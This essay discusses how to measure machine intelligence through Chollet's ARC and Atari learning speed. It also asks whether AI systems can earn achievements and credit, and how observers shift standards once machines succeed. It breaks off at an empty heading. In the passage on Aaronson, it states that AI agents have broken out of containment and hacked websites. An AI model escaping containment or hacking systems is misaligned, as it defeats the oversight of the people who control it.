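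Suppose the shortest program that can play new levels of a game well is 1,000 bits long. One learner starts with 100 of these bits, gets 300 from practice and has to work out the other 600. If we count the skill reached as 1, this learner's score is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. A second system starts with 600 bits from its builders, gets 200 from practice and has to work out only 200. It plays just as well, but its score is 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.25, a sixth of the first learner's.

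Nobody can calculate these scores for real systems, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a task. The ARC puzzles are Chollet's practical substitute. To keep priors equal, they rely only on knowledge he thinks people are born with, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and how small numbers and simple shapes work. To limit experience, each puzzle has only a few examples.

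### Does it matter where a skill came from?

One objection is that usefulness doesn't depend on how a system got its skill. A hospital that wants to find tumours on scans should choose the program that misses fewest, even if its builders needed ten million scans to train it. Chollet agrees that performance on a task is the right measure of success when that task, exactly as specified, is all we want from the system. His measure matters when the task may change, for example if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating patients unlike those in the training data. A system that relied on large amounts of data to learn the first task may then need another ten million scans.

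Another objection is that the formula gives little credit for knowledge. An experienced surgeon who already knows how to do an operation has less to learn than a bright student, so she would score lower for that operation. That would be absurd for a measure of competence, but Chollet is trying to measure how efficiently someone acquires skills. It is less clear whether "intelligence" is the right name for this. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that such efficiency is all people mean by the word, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. Chollet says that other definitions may be equally valid, and that he wants one that is useful for research.

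The formula also counts only information, so two systems that learn equally well from the same examples get the same score even if one uses a thousand times as much computing power. Chollet mentions computation, time and energy as possible additions, and computation at least would matter to anyone paying for the system.

### Two hours with a joystick

Atari games allow a rough comparison of learning speed because researchers can count how long a program has played. The tester whose scores set the human baseline practiced each game for about two hours. In 2015, the program DQN had about 38 days of continuous play at each game, or more than 900 hours.

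Later programs scored higher partly because they practised much more. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) notes that training had reached 100 billion frames, equal to 52.7 years of non-stop play. No person could have played that much, because the games had not existed for that long. By then, the best programs had about 250,000 times as much practice as the tester.

Other researchers tried to reduce the amount of practice instead. Their usual test, Atari 100k, covers 26 games and allows 400,000 frames of practice on each. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) equates this to 1.85 hours of play, about what a person needs to become reasonably good. In 2021 the program EfficientZero became the first to beat the tester's score on the median game under this limit. In six years, programs had closed a gap of about 500 to 1 in hours of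 play, at least on a typical game.

These programs are still weak at some games. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) compares four methods on the same test, and the best reached normalised scores of only about 15 in Alien and 16 in Amidar, where the tester's score is 100. The programs also take more than two hours to learn from two hours of play, because they go over the same experience many times. The 2025 program needed 17 hours on a graphics processor to learn Breakout, and two others needed 27 and 75.

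Saying that the tester learned in two hours may seem unfair, because she could already recognise objects, knew that balls bounce and could guess that a skull means danger, whereas DQN began with a random network. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how much such knowledge helps. They built a simple platform game that people finished in about two minutes. When they changed its appearance so that players could no longer use some of what they knew about objects, people took more than twenty minutes.

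Evolution probably accounts for only part of this head start. Chollet argues that it can pass on only a little information, about features of the world that stay the same for very long periods. It could have prepared people for moving objects, but hardly for joysticks and skull symbols. People learn about those while growing up, and a twenty-year-old has been awake for more than 100,000 hours. DQN's practice on all 49 of its games comes to about 45,000 hours, which is less experience than the twenty-year-old has had.

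However, her 100,000 hours help with every game she tries, and with cooking and arithmetic too. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that DQN's design and training procedure worked for each game, but that a network trained on one game could not play another well. Comparing hours is therefore a fair way to measure how much practice each needs to learn one more game. Since no adult starts with nothing, the comparison can't show whether a brain would learn faster than a program if both did.

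Language models now have a head start too, since they learn about games and much else from text before they play anything. If we overlook what the tester learned in twenty years of life, we should also overlook what GPT-6 Astra learned from text, even if Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in so few actions only because it had read far more than any person.

### What counts as a general system?

AlphaZero is a general *method* that has to train a separate program for each game, such as chess or Go, while a language model is a general *system*, because the same trained copy can answer medical questions and write code. A method can still prove more widely useful than it first appears. In 2019 Chollet knew of no application of AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games, but in 2024 DeepMind used AlphaZero's learning method in AlphaProof to prove olympiad problems.

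A high score is better evidence of broad ability when nobody built the system for the task, because the score has fewer other explanations. Suppose we think there is a 20 per cent chance that a system has broad reasoning ability, and it then does very well on a set of puzzles. If its builders designed it for these puzzles, the chance of such a score might be 95 per cent with broad ability and 80 per cent without it. By Bayes' rule, the score then raises the probability of broad ability only to 0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8), or about 23 per cent. If nobody prepared the system for the puzzles, the chances might be 70 and 5 per cent, and the same score would raise the probability to about 78 per cent.

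With language models, it is often hard to know which of these calculations applies. A company can train a model on many contest problems or puzzles, using automatic marking, and still sell it as a general model. For example, ARC Prize tested an early version of o3 on its puzzles, and OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained that version on 75 per cent of the public training puzzles. This was within the rules, since ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for training, and the test puzzles were new. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not say how much the training had helped. Developers can also design the software around a model for a specific task, as *Tycho*'s developers did for ARC-AGI-3.

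Chollet distinguishes between what is new to a system and what is new to its developer. A puzzle may be new to the model even though the developer knew what kind of puzzle to expect and prepared the model for it. His measure of generalisation difficulty accounts for this by including whatever the developer built into the system beforehand. He also warns that when a public program generates a game's levels, developers can create as much practice as they want, so good results on "unseen" levels may show little.

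Training on similar problems does not by itself make a model narrow. Olympiad contestants spend years on old papers, and people still value their medals. The difference is partly quantity, since a student may work through a few thousand problems and a company can give a model millions. It also matters whether the model improves at other tasks. Suppose that training on contest problems raises a model's score on new ones from 40 to 90 per cent. If its score on physics problems, which were not part of the training, also rises from 40 to 70, the model has probably learned something about reasoning in general. If its physics score stays at 40, it has mostly learned to solve contest problems.

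It is reasonable to call a system general if one trained copy does well across a wide range of tasks, including kinds of task its developers did not prepare it for. Today's best language models clearly handle a wide range, and they no longer fit Chollet's 2019 description of neural networks as systems that could cope only with situations close to their training data. It is harder for outsiders to check whether a model can do kinds of task it wasn't prepared for, because companies rarely publish what they trained it on. Testers can get around this by writing a new kind of task after training has ended. This works best the first time, because once the results are public, developers can prepare the next model for that kind of task.

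## Does an achievement require effort, and who earns the credit?

IBM's engineers and the grandmasters who advised them built so much chess knowledge into Deep Blue that most people would credit them with its win over Kasparov. AlphaZero is a harder case, because its builders gave it no chess strategy and could not have found its moves themselves. Perhaps the program earned the credit for beating Stockfish, or perhaps the win was nobody's achievement, just as nobody achieves anything when an acorn grows into an oak. The acorn example comes from the philosopher Gwen Bradford, whose book *Achievement* (2015) is the usual starting point for this question.

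### What Bradford requires

Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a process that is both difficult and competent and ends in a product. The product may be worthless in itself. Being at the top of Mount Everest does nobody much good, but climbing there is an achievement and arriving by helicopter isn't, because only the climb is difficult. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most other people. The competence requirement rules out success by someone who is badly confused about what he is doing, but it allows for luck, which helped with the development of penicillin. Bradford also counts many failures as achievements, so a mathematician who works on a theorem for ten years without proving it may still have achieved something.

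She defines difficulty as effort by the person who acts. *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (Dunkle, 2019) explains that she treats effort as a basic feature of experience, which a person feels and which comes in degrees. Only intense effort counts, since otherwise a long enough evening of mindless television would be harder than a short, exhausting task. The amount of intense effort must also be well above average for that kind of activity.

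Bradford uses *perfectionism* to explain why difficulty can make something better, even though we usually try to avoid it. Perfectionism is the view that a good life consists in developing and using the capacities characteristic of human beings. She argues that the will is one of these capacities, and that we use it most when something is hard. Doing something competently uses another of them, reason. People who bake their own bread when they could buy better loaves seem to value some difficulty for its own sake.

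A machine easily meets the requirement of a process and a product, but difficulty is a problem. AlphaGo can play millions of games in the time a person needs for tens or hundreds, and Karlan (2023), in *Human achievement and artificial intelligence*, remarks that Go may be the easiest thing in the world for it. Counting computation as effort would make some machine feats look difficult. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). If all of them ran throughout, that makes 880,000 hours, or about a century. But counting computation would also mean that a wasteful program achieves more than an efficient one. AlphaGo Zero beat the older AlphaGo with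 a twelfth of the chips, and nobody thinks less of its wins because it used fewer.

Competence is easier to attribute to AI. Bradford understands it as having enough justified true beliefs about what one is doing, and Karlan doubts that AlphaGo has the right kind of beliefs. *Artificial achievements* (2023) argues instead that AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol had every essential feature on Bradford's list and that the achievement belonged to the system itself. The claim about competence is more plausible for language models than it was for AlphaGo, since a model that writes a proof also gives a reason for each step.

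Effort still looks like the real obstacle. Unless AlphaGo has feelings, saying that it found Go difficult must mean something other than that it felt strain. But difficulty in that other sense doesn't involve the will, which was supposed to explain why difficulty is valuable. *Artificial achievements* also raises the possibility that, if machines can achieve things, some achievements have no value as achievements. Their results could still be very valuable, as a cure for a disease would be.

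### Achievements that come easily

Effort also causes trouble for Bradford's account when it is applied to people. Hirji (2018), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, adapts an example from Virginia Woolf about William and Judith, equally gifted siblings in Elizabethan England. William goes to school and then to London, where he writes classics. Judith does the housework, marries against her will and writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper. If Judith has to struggle more than William, Bradford's account implies that her achievement is more valuable than his in the essential respect. It also implies that she would have achieved less in that respect if her life had been easier and her poems much better.

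Hirji thinks this gets things backwards, because the injustice is that Judith never got to develop her talent. Bradford can reply that William's poems have other kinds of value, and that it was remarkable for Judith to write anything at all. That seems true, but it is a reason to admire her persistence rather than her poetry.

On Hirji's account, an achievement is a competent process that tests the limit of one of the agent's capacities. The will is only one of these capacities, alongside creativity and physical skill. A violinist who plays a very difficult concerto without strain is using her skill to the full, and part of what we admire is how easy it is for her.

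This account gives fairly sensible results when extended to machines. A phone is nowhere near its limit when it multiplies two twenty-digit numbers. Claude Mythos Preview was probably much nearer to its limit when it spent 60 hours finding the weakness in HAWK. But Hirji is a perfectionist too, and the capacities she means are characteristically human. It isn't obvious that it is good for a machine to use its capacities to the full, so anyone extending the account would have to argue for that.

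For Dunkle, a task is difficult if the average competitor would need unusual effort to do it, however little the winner needs. This resolves the violinist case. For a machine, difficulty depends on who counts as a competitor, and if people do, the phone's multiplication becomes a magnificent achievement. Dunkle can avoid this conclusion because his theory compares agents and is about what makes the achiever's life go better, and a phone presumably has no life that could go better or worse.

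Choi, in *The Nature of Achievement*, judges an achievement by what was produced rather than by the effort involved. A product can be an achievement if it is worth more, in its field, than most of what others have produced or could produce. In Choi's example, a researcher of average skill misreads a word in an ancient document and so happens to find a lost book by Diogenes. Choi counts this as an achievement, but not her equally unlikely discovery of her son's hidden scribble book. The attack on HAWK would pass this test, even if it only applied known tools thoroughly. But Choi still requires that the achiever's agency played some part. Even if achievement doesn't require effort, then, we still have to decide whether an AI system acts in the relevant sense, which Karlan and *Artificial achievements* disagree about.

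### Lee Sedol's complaint

Lee retired from professional Go in 2019, three years after AlphaGo beat him, and blamed programs like it. He said that even if he became the best human player, there would be "an entity that cannot be defeated". Karlan notes that he may have had other reasons. Lee's statement was also too strong, because he had beaten AlphaGo once himself, and an amateur later used a trick to beat a stronger program repeatedly. But many people shared his feeling, and Karlan asks whether it is justified.

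Karlan argues that being the greatest of all time has little value in itself, in response to the view that it is a special achievement that machines have put out of human reach. If the universe contained only five Go players, all bad, one of them would be the greatest ever, and it would hardly matter. When two brilliant players fight a long series of close games, most of the value lies in the games rather than in who narrowly wins. Machines may also not belong in the ranking at all, just as Usain Bolt is no less of a sprinter because a fighter jet could beat him over 400 metres.

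An opponent could object that thinking differs from running, because people have always known that horses outrun them, but until recently only people could play Go. Karlan replies that perfectionism values capacities because they are characteristic of us, not because nobody else has them. If aliens with wills like ours appeared, exercising our own would be no less worthwhile. This reply is convincing about the value of playing well, but less convincing about Lee, who had spent his life trying to be the best at Go and could reasonably mind that the goal had changed.

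Another worry is that AI will make achievements too easy, because anyone can learn the machine's moves. Karlan expects people to use better training to reach higher levels instead, and chess supports his view. Programs have been better than people for about twenty years, yet grandmasters still compete for large prizes, and more people than ever play online. Players have also adopted openings that programs found. People still play Go too, and Shin Jin-seo's win over KataGo made the news even though people knew he had needed a handicap.

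Karlan takes displacement more seriously. Biologists once needed great skill to work out how a protein folds, but DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts this from the protein's chemical sequence. Universities had paid people with that skill because biology needed the structures, not because they valued the activity for its own sake. People could go on working out structures as a hobby, but few would get a salary for it. Karlan also worries that the rich will have the best AI training and others will no longer be able to compete. In 2023 he said he would be very surprised to see free equivalents of AlphaGo with comparable computing power in the near future.

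For Go, this fear was already out of date, because KataGo was free and played better than any person on hardware a keen amateur could afford. The fear looks more realistic for research. Daily Baltic gives an estimate of at least $10 million for the computing and electricity behind the Navier–Stokes result, and few mathematics departments could pay that much. If prices fall as they did for the ARC-AGI puzzles, that barrier may not last, but by then someone else will have solved the famous problems.

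### The achievement gap

AI can also leave a person in her job but take away most of what she could be proud of in it. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) judge an achievement by the value of the output, the person's part in causing it, how much effort, time or stress it took her, and whether she did it voluntarily. They balance these factors against each other, and accept that Mozart might have composed a great opera with little effort. An *achievement gap* opens when automation leaves people with too small a part in a valuable result for it to count as their achievement.

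The size of the gap depends on how people and machines divide the work. An Amazon warehouse worker walks a route planned by an algorithm, and an Uber driver no longer has to find customers or choose a route. They may work just as hard as before, but they no longer do the planning, which required judgement. People who maintain machines are like a band's road crew, who are indispensable but don't play the music, though Karlan thinks that keeping a complicated machine running might be a real achievement. Supervisors do best, since they still decide what to make.

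Danaher and Nyholm argue that even supervisors can lose out on achievement, as AlphaGo's designers did because they were not responsible for its particular winning moves. But the designers' achievement seems to lie in the program itself. They set out to build one that could beat a top professional, which nobody had managed before, and they did it competently and, as far as anyone can tell, with great effort. A chess teacher likewise deserves no less credit when her pupil finds moves she would have missed.

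The Navier–Stokes result fits the argument better. According to Daily Baltic, several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as subject experts. They helped produce an extremely valuable result, but their contribution was small compared with its value. In the HAWK case, too, the supervising researcher mostly gave advice on managing the project. These people achieved something, but much less than someone who had solved the same problems alone. They haven't lost much, since they probably would not have solved the problems otherwise. The people who lost out are the specialists who had spent years on the equations and can no longer be first.

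*The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) distinguishes two versions of the thesis. The weak version is that automation may cause achievement gaps, and the strong version is that it reduces achievement in the workplace on balance. The weak version can be true even if the strong one is false. A programmer who directs twenty AI agents can no longer take credit for writing the code, but her choices about what to build and throw away may decide whether the product works. If they do, she has lost one kind of achievement and gained another, and may be no worse off overall.

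In a more extreme example from Nyholm, described in Big Think, a DeepMind employee placed AlphaGo's stones during the match with Lee, and nobody regarded him as the new champion. The article suggests that he may not have fully understood the rules, but he was Aja Huang, a strong amateur player and one of AlphaGo's main programmers. Huang deserved a good deal of credit for the win because he had helped program AlphaGo, but anyone who could read a screen could have placed the stones.

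### Does effort make people like a thing more?

Philosophers argue about whether effort adds value, and psychologists have tested whether people act as if it does. In 2004 Justin Kruger and colleagues published three experiments on what they called the effort heuristic. In the first, everyone read the same poem, but some people were told that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others that he had spent 18. Those told 18 hours thought the poem was better and put a higher price on it. In the second, people compared two paintings and tended to prefer the one they were told had taken 26 hours over the one said to have taken 4. In the third, people judged pictures of old armour, and the stated time made more difference when blurring made the quality hard to see.

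Judging the quality of a work by how long it took is reasonable when the maker is a person, because people usually do better work if they take longer. It fails for machines because a language model can write a sonnet in seconds, and running it on a slower computer would only delay the same sonnet.

In more recent experiments, people see identical works, and only the stated creator varies. PsyPost's *people consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports on a series with thousands of participants. Readers rated a text lower if they believed a machine had written it. The researchers varied the form, the narrator, the emotional tone and whether the characters were humans, aliens or robots, but none of these changes consistently reduced this effect. Another experiment, with 3,590 people, tested whether the setting in which they judged the text mattered.

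The label "written by AI" changes several beliefs at once, and any of them could explain why readers mark AI texts down. Readers may think that nobody worked hard on the text, that it is unoriginal, that nobody meant what it says, or that machines are taking writers' jobs. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the label and the stated effort independently, for example by telling some readers that a person spent 40 hours directing the machine. If effort were the whole explanation, the penalty should nearly disappear for those readers.

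*Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* reports a pair of studies in which 774 people in Britain judged identical paintings. The descriptions said that an artist had made them by hand, with a standard AI system, or with one personalised to the artist. People gave the artist more credit when the system was personalised, but they didn't find the paintings more beautiful. This is weak evidence against the idea that a single judgement about effort drives both credit and perceived quality. It is weak because people may not have thought that personalisation meant more work.

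Credit for text seems to work the same way. In *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) asked 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore about credit for AI-generated text. Participants generally gave users more credit for a beneficial text if the model had learned from the users' own earlier writing. Some philosophers suspect that using AI makes it harder to earn credit for a good result but no easier to escape blame for a bad one. If that is right, people have a reason to hide their use of AI.

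### Who should get the prize?

When an AI system solves a problem, the credit could go to at least four candidates: the system, the people who built it, the person who gave it the problem, and the person who checks and publishes the answer.

The people who build an AI system have the strongest precedent for claiming credit for what it achieves. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, although neither of them had worked out the millions of protein structures it predicted. They had, however, built it for that purpose. A company has a weaker claim when it trains a general model and a stranger uses it to break a cipher. The company made this possible, as a good university makes its graduates' discoveries possible, but we don't normally give the university the prize for those discoveries.

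The person who gave the system its problem deserves more credit if the problem was hard to find. Anyone can copy a famous conjecture into a chat window, but choosing to attack HAWK, or noticing that two fields share an unasked question, may take insight. Mathematicians have long honoured people for good questions, including Bernhard Riemann, who is famous for a hypothesis he couldn't prove.

A person who checks a result mainly takes on responsibility for it. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors ruled that a chatbot can't be an author, since it can't take responsibility for a paper's accuracy. This doesn't settle who achieved the result, because a researcher who signs a paper largely written by AI will have to correct or withdraw it if it is wrong, even if she contributed none of the ideas. Agents4Science, an online conference that researchers at Stanford organised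 in October 2025, did the opposite and required an AI system as first author, though people still had to submit the papers.

Contest organisers can avoid the question by ranking machines separately from people, as the olympiad in artificial intelligence did in 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of seven problems, could not do that. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, according to the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). By early December the organisers were considering who should get the money, according to a BBC report cited in Busan Ilbo's *AI가 푼 리만 가설, 상금 13억 원 누가 받나* (2026).

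The Clay Institute called Anthropic's Riemann proof historic but held back the prize, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). A computer had checked every step, but the rules also require mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it. This requirement has nothing to do with effort, and people have had to wait too. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010. But the requirement does give human mathematicians a part in earning the prize, because somebody has to explain the proof well enough for others to follow it.

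OpenAI has said that it won't seek the Millennium Prize for its Navier–Stokes result, so the Clay Mathematics Institute won't have to decide whether to award it to the company. But dividing the credit was already hard when only people were involved. Perelman turned down his million dollars, objecting that the institute had left out Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own.

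## Do observers change the standard once a machine meets it?

The Clay Mathematics Institute wrote its prize rules long before any machine could meet them, so it can withhold the money without changing its standard. Few people have written down as carefully what a machine must do to count as intelligent. The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. There can be good reasons to stop counting a task, though people who complain about the effect usually suspect wounded pride.

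### Where the idea comes from

The best-known version of the complaint is "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Writers usually credit it to John McCarthy, who gave the field its name. O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, found no one crediting McCarthy before October 2011, the month he died. Three popular books on AI rely on Vardi's 2012 magazine editorial, *Artificial Intelligence*, as their source.

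In 1971 Donald Michie credited Bertram Raphael with a similar remark, that AI is a collective name for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve properly by computer. This describes how a research field gets its label. For example, programs that factor polynomials and differentiate formulas began as AI research and now belong to the study of algorithms, a change that did not require anyone to deny that algebra takes intelligence.

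Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. According to Tesler's *CV*, what he actually said, in about 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was talking about people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and so have to call anything a machine or an animal can do something other than intelligence. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote in 1979 that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple informal problem, a chorus of critics replied that this wasn't thinking.

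McCarthy, famous for the complaint, also discounted a machine's success when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but he gave a reason. Vardi reports that McCarthy was disappointed because the machine won through computing power, without the deep understanding of chess that expert players have.

### What Hofstadter thought a chess champion would need

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Hofstadter wrote that a program might come to beat anyone at chess, but not one that could only play chess. He expected such a program to have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person, so it might refuse a game and ask to talk about poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, quotes the passage and considers it thoroughly disproved. Deep Blue couldn't talk about poetry or even chess. Davis points out that it couldn't say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever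 reach a white one.

In February 1996, over a year before Deep Blue's match win over Kasparov, Hofstadter told a reporter, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* also quotes his explanation that a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess, much as people can fly without flapping wings. He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker.

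Hofstadter's change of mind resembles the AI effect, but he was openly correcting his own published prediction. He also had good evidence, since Deep Blue's builders knew how it worked and had put in nothing like the general intelligence he had expected. He had less support for his view of what still separated people from machines, because he had once felt equally sure about chess. His book had treated chess as a creative pursuit comparable to composing music or writing literature. He now thought chess lacked the emotional depth of those arts, and said it would be terrible if a computer produced music or literature at an artistic level.

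But he kept to the new standard. The Decoder reported that in 2023 he named chess, Go, translation and finally poetry as steps that had shaken his belief that machines would not soon become much smarter than people.

### When a revision is justified

A standard like Hofstadter's assumes that a task requires a certain ability. If a machine does the task, either it has the ability or the assumption was wrong. To tell which, we need evidence from outside the task about whether the machine has the ability. There was plenty of such evidence about Deep Blue, so observers were justified in concluding that chess doesn't require general intelligence.

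It is evasive to replace a standard stated in advance with a harder one without giving a reason. The argument that machines can't think, so whatever they do can't require thought, is a poor reason for changing the standard, because it would mean no machine could ever pass a test.

David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, came close to this position in *Time* during the 1997 match. He wrote that people need their minds to do arithmetic, but we learned from calculators that it can be done without one, and he drew the same conclusion about chess. That seems right for both machines. But he also held that computers would never have minds, whatever they did. He can't be accused of moving the standard, because he never accepted a feat as one, but this also means that no feat could show him to be wrong.

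Selmer Bringsjord, who was building a story-writing program at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, proposed a new test in MIT Technology Review's *Chess is Too Easy* (1998). He argued that a mindless procedure could in theory play perfect chess by following every line of play to its end. In his test, a computer and a master storyteller would each write a story of under 500 words from the same opening sentence, and the computer would win if a judge couldn't tell which story it had written. Bringsjord chose stories because he believed authors have to feel what it is like to be their characters, and he predicted that machines would never match the best authors.

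This revision was justified because Bringsjord gave his reasons and described the new test before any machine could pass it. But he made the same kind of assumption about stories that Hofstadter had made about chess. If a language model passed, we could conclude either that it has feelings or that good short stories can be written without them. Choosing between these conclusions would be harder than it was for Deep Blue, because a language model gets its abilities from training and its developers often can't explain how they work.

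The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, shows how people can drop a standard without discussing it. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. Bringsjord thought the test far too hard for the computers of 1998. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed it in 2025, with little news coverage. One respectable reason to give the test little weight is that people were already known to be easy to fool. In 1966 ELIZA, a very simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, reportedly convinced many users that it understood them. Still, anyone who treated the test as decisive until a machine passed it should give this reason, or a better one, for no longer doing so.

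Critics can also be too vague for their claims to be tested. In *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, Downes (2026) comments on interviews with five experts, most of whom think that human and machine intelligence are fundamentally different. He complains that they don't explain the difference, and suspects that they don't know what it is. Critics can't say which test would reveal what a machine lacks unless they can say what that is. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is more useful in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), where she discusses better ways to measure machine cognition and why AI doesn't reason as people do.

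When a machine succeeds at a task, sometimes the right response is to keep treating the task as a sign of intelligence and give up an assumption about what intelligence requires. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, learned from Hofstadter's book when he was young that self-reference would be a large part of the secret of intelligence. But in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) points out that today's models beat most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks, and nobody had to build self-reference into them. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its success changed only what people thought chess required. Success across a wide range of tasks makes it more plausible that intelligence itself requires less than people assumed.

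### What people call essentially human

Quotations from well-known critics can't show how common the AI effect is. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, two psychologists at Stanford, published experiments in 2023 on whether news about AI changes people's views of what makes us human. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they listed 20 human attributes. They thought people share ten of these with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. They considered the other ten distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and having relationships. They then asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were on each. The respondents rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

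In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher than those who read about trees. Santoro and Monin had also expected the AI group to rate the shared attributes lower, but it didn't. Across five studies with 5,111 participants in all, they found that merely mentioning advances in AI raised the ratings of the distinctive attributes. One study tested whether participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

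Santoro and Monin call their result the AI effect, but it differs somewhat from what Tesler described. If people stopped valuing whatever machines can do, the ratings for logic and language should have fallen, but they didn't. People in the study also rated what is essential to being human, not what shows intelligence, and someone can think love is essential to being human without thinking it takes intelligence. The participants gave their ratings just after reading an article, so the study doesn't show whether the change lasts. Santoro and Monin note that they collected their data before most people had heard of ChatGPT, and ask whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened.

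Contact with a chatbot may even have the opposite effect. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024) asked people about the ability to act and to feel, before and after they saw a language model's answers. Afterwards, participants rated themselves higher on both abilities but considered these abilities less uniquely human. *AI-induced dehumanization* suggests a possible explanation. In its experiments, machines with social and emotional skills made people judge actual humans as less human, while machines with abilities that people lack had a contrasting effect. A friendly, fluent answer may make people and machines seem alike, whereas an article about AI's triumphs may emphasise their differences.

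### Aaronson's shell game

A week after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Aaronson published *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (15 September 2026), where he accused some critics of playing a shell game. By his account, they say that of course AI can now do the latest thing and that nobody ever denied it, although they themselves did. They then name something AI can't do yet and promise to rethink everything when it can.

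Aaronson compares this with what he and his sceptical colleagues would have said in 2006. They thought an AI takeover was a fantasy, and that if it ever became likely, there would be clear warning signs. AI agents would break out of containment and hack websites, and AI would solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even one with a Millennium Prize, and that would be the time to panic. Aaronson says these things have now happened and he has to accept what follows. He asks whether he would have agreed that the news looked like the start of runaway growth in machine intelligence if someone had shown it to him twenty years ago. He thinks he would have, and he doesn't let himself take that back.

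The critic Aaronson describes is clearly evasive, since he replaces his old standard and misreports what it was. But Aaronson doesn't name anyone, and several honest critics can look like one evasive critic. Suppose one person said in 2015 that a machine would have to win at Go, and another said it would have to prove an important theorem. The first was convinced in 2016 and stopped arguing. If we now hear only from the second, "the critics" may seem to have moved from Go to theorems, although neither person changed her standard. To show that somebody was evasive, we need that person's statements from before and after a machine met the standard.

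Aaronson's refusal to take anything back is a good rule for a bet, but too strict for someone trying to learn. In 2006 a sceptic might have chosen a Millennium problem as her test because she thought only a mind with all our other abilities could solve one. If the system that solved it turned out to lack many of those abilities, she could justifiably revise that view, as Hofstadter did about chess. She would have to say which abilities were missing and how she knew. She would also have to explain the agents that escaped containment, since they were a separate warning sign.

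Some sceptics have openly changed their minds. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models still couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that they were now close. He had also doubted that language models could produce new insights, but they had since solved important open problems in mathematics. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has some stake in the new view, but a public leaderboard supports it. On 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a forecasting tournament, including first.

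### Seeing too much in a score

Observers also make the opposite mistake, which Brooks complained of, and read a person's abilities into a machine's score. In 1996 Frederick Friedel, who advised Kasparov on computers, said that Deep Blue showed the beginning of intelligence and that "you can smell it", although Deep Blue couldn't say what checkmate was. Experts have made this kind of mistake about the whole field too. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

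Companies benefit when people make this mistake, because a record at one task helps them sell a product for many others. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that calling chess programs, translation software, face matching and chatbots all "AI" is part of the marketing pitch, because the shared name suggests that they are a single technology. Companies can also change the standard themselves. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Cerf (2026) quotes Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, complaining that promoters weren't satisfied with "AI" and moved on to "AGI" and then "superintelligence".

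Money can depend on where the standard is set. Microsoft has the right to be first to use OpenAI's technology in products until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI. Since October 2025, their contract has required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration, according to Scientific American. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The panel is a sensible protection against a self-serving declaration, but its members could still disagree about what counts as "most" work and which humans a system has to outperform.

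### Who expected too little?

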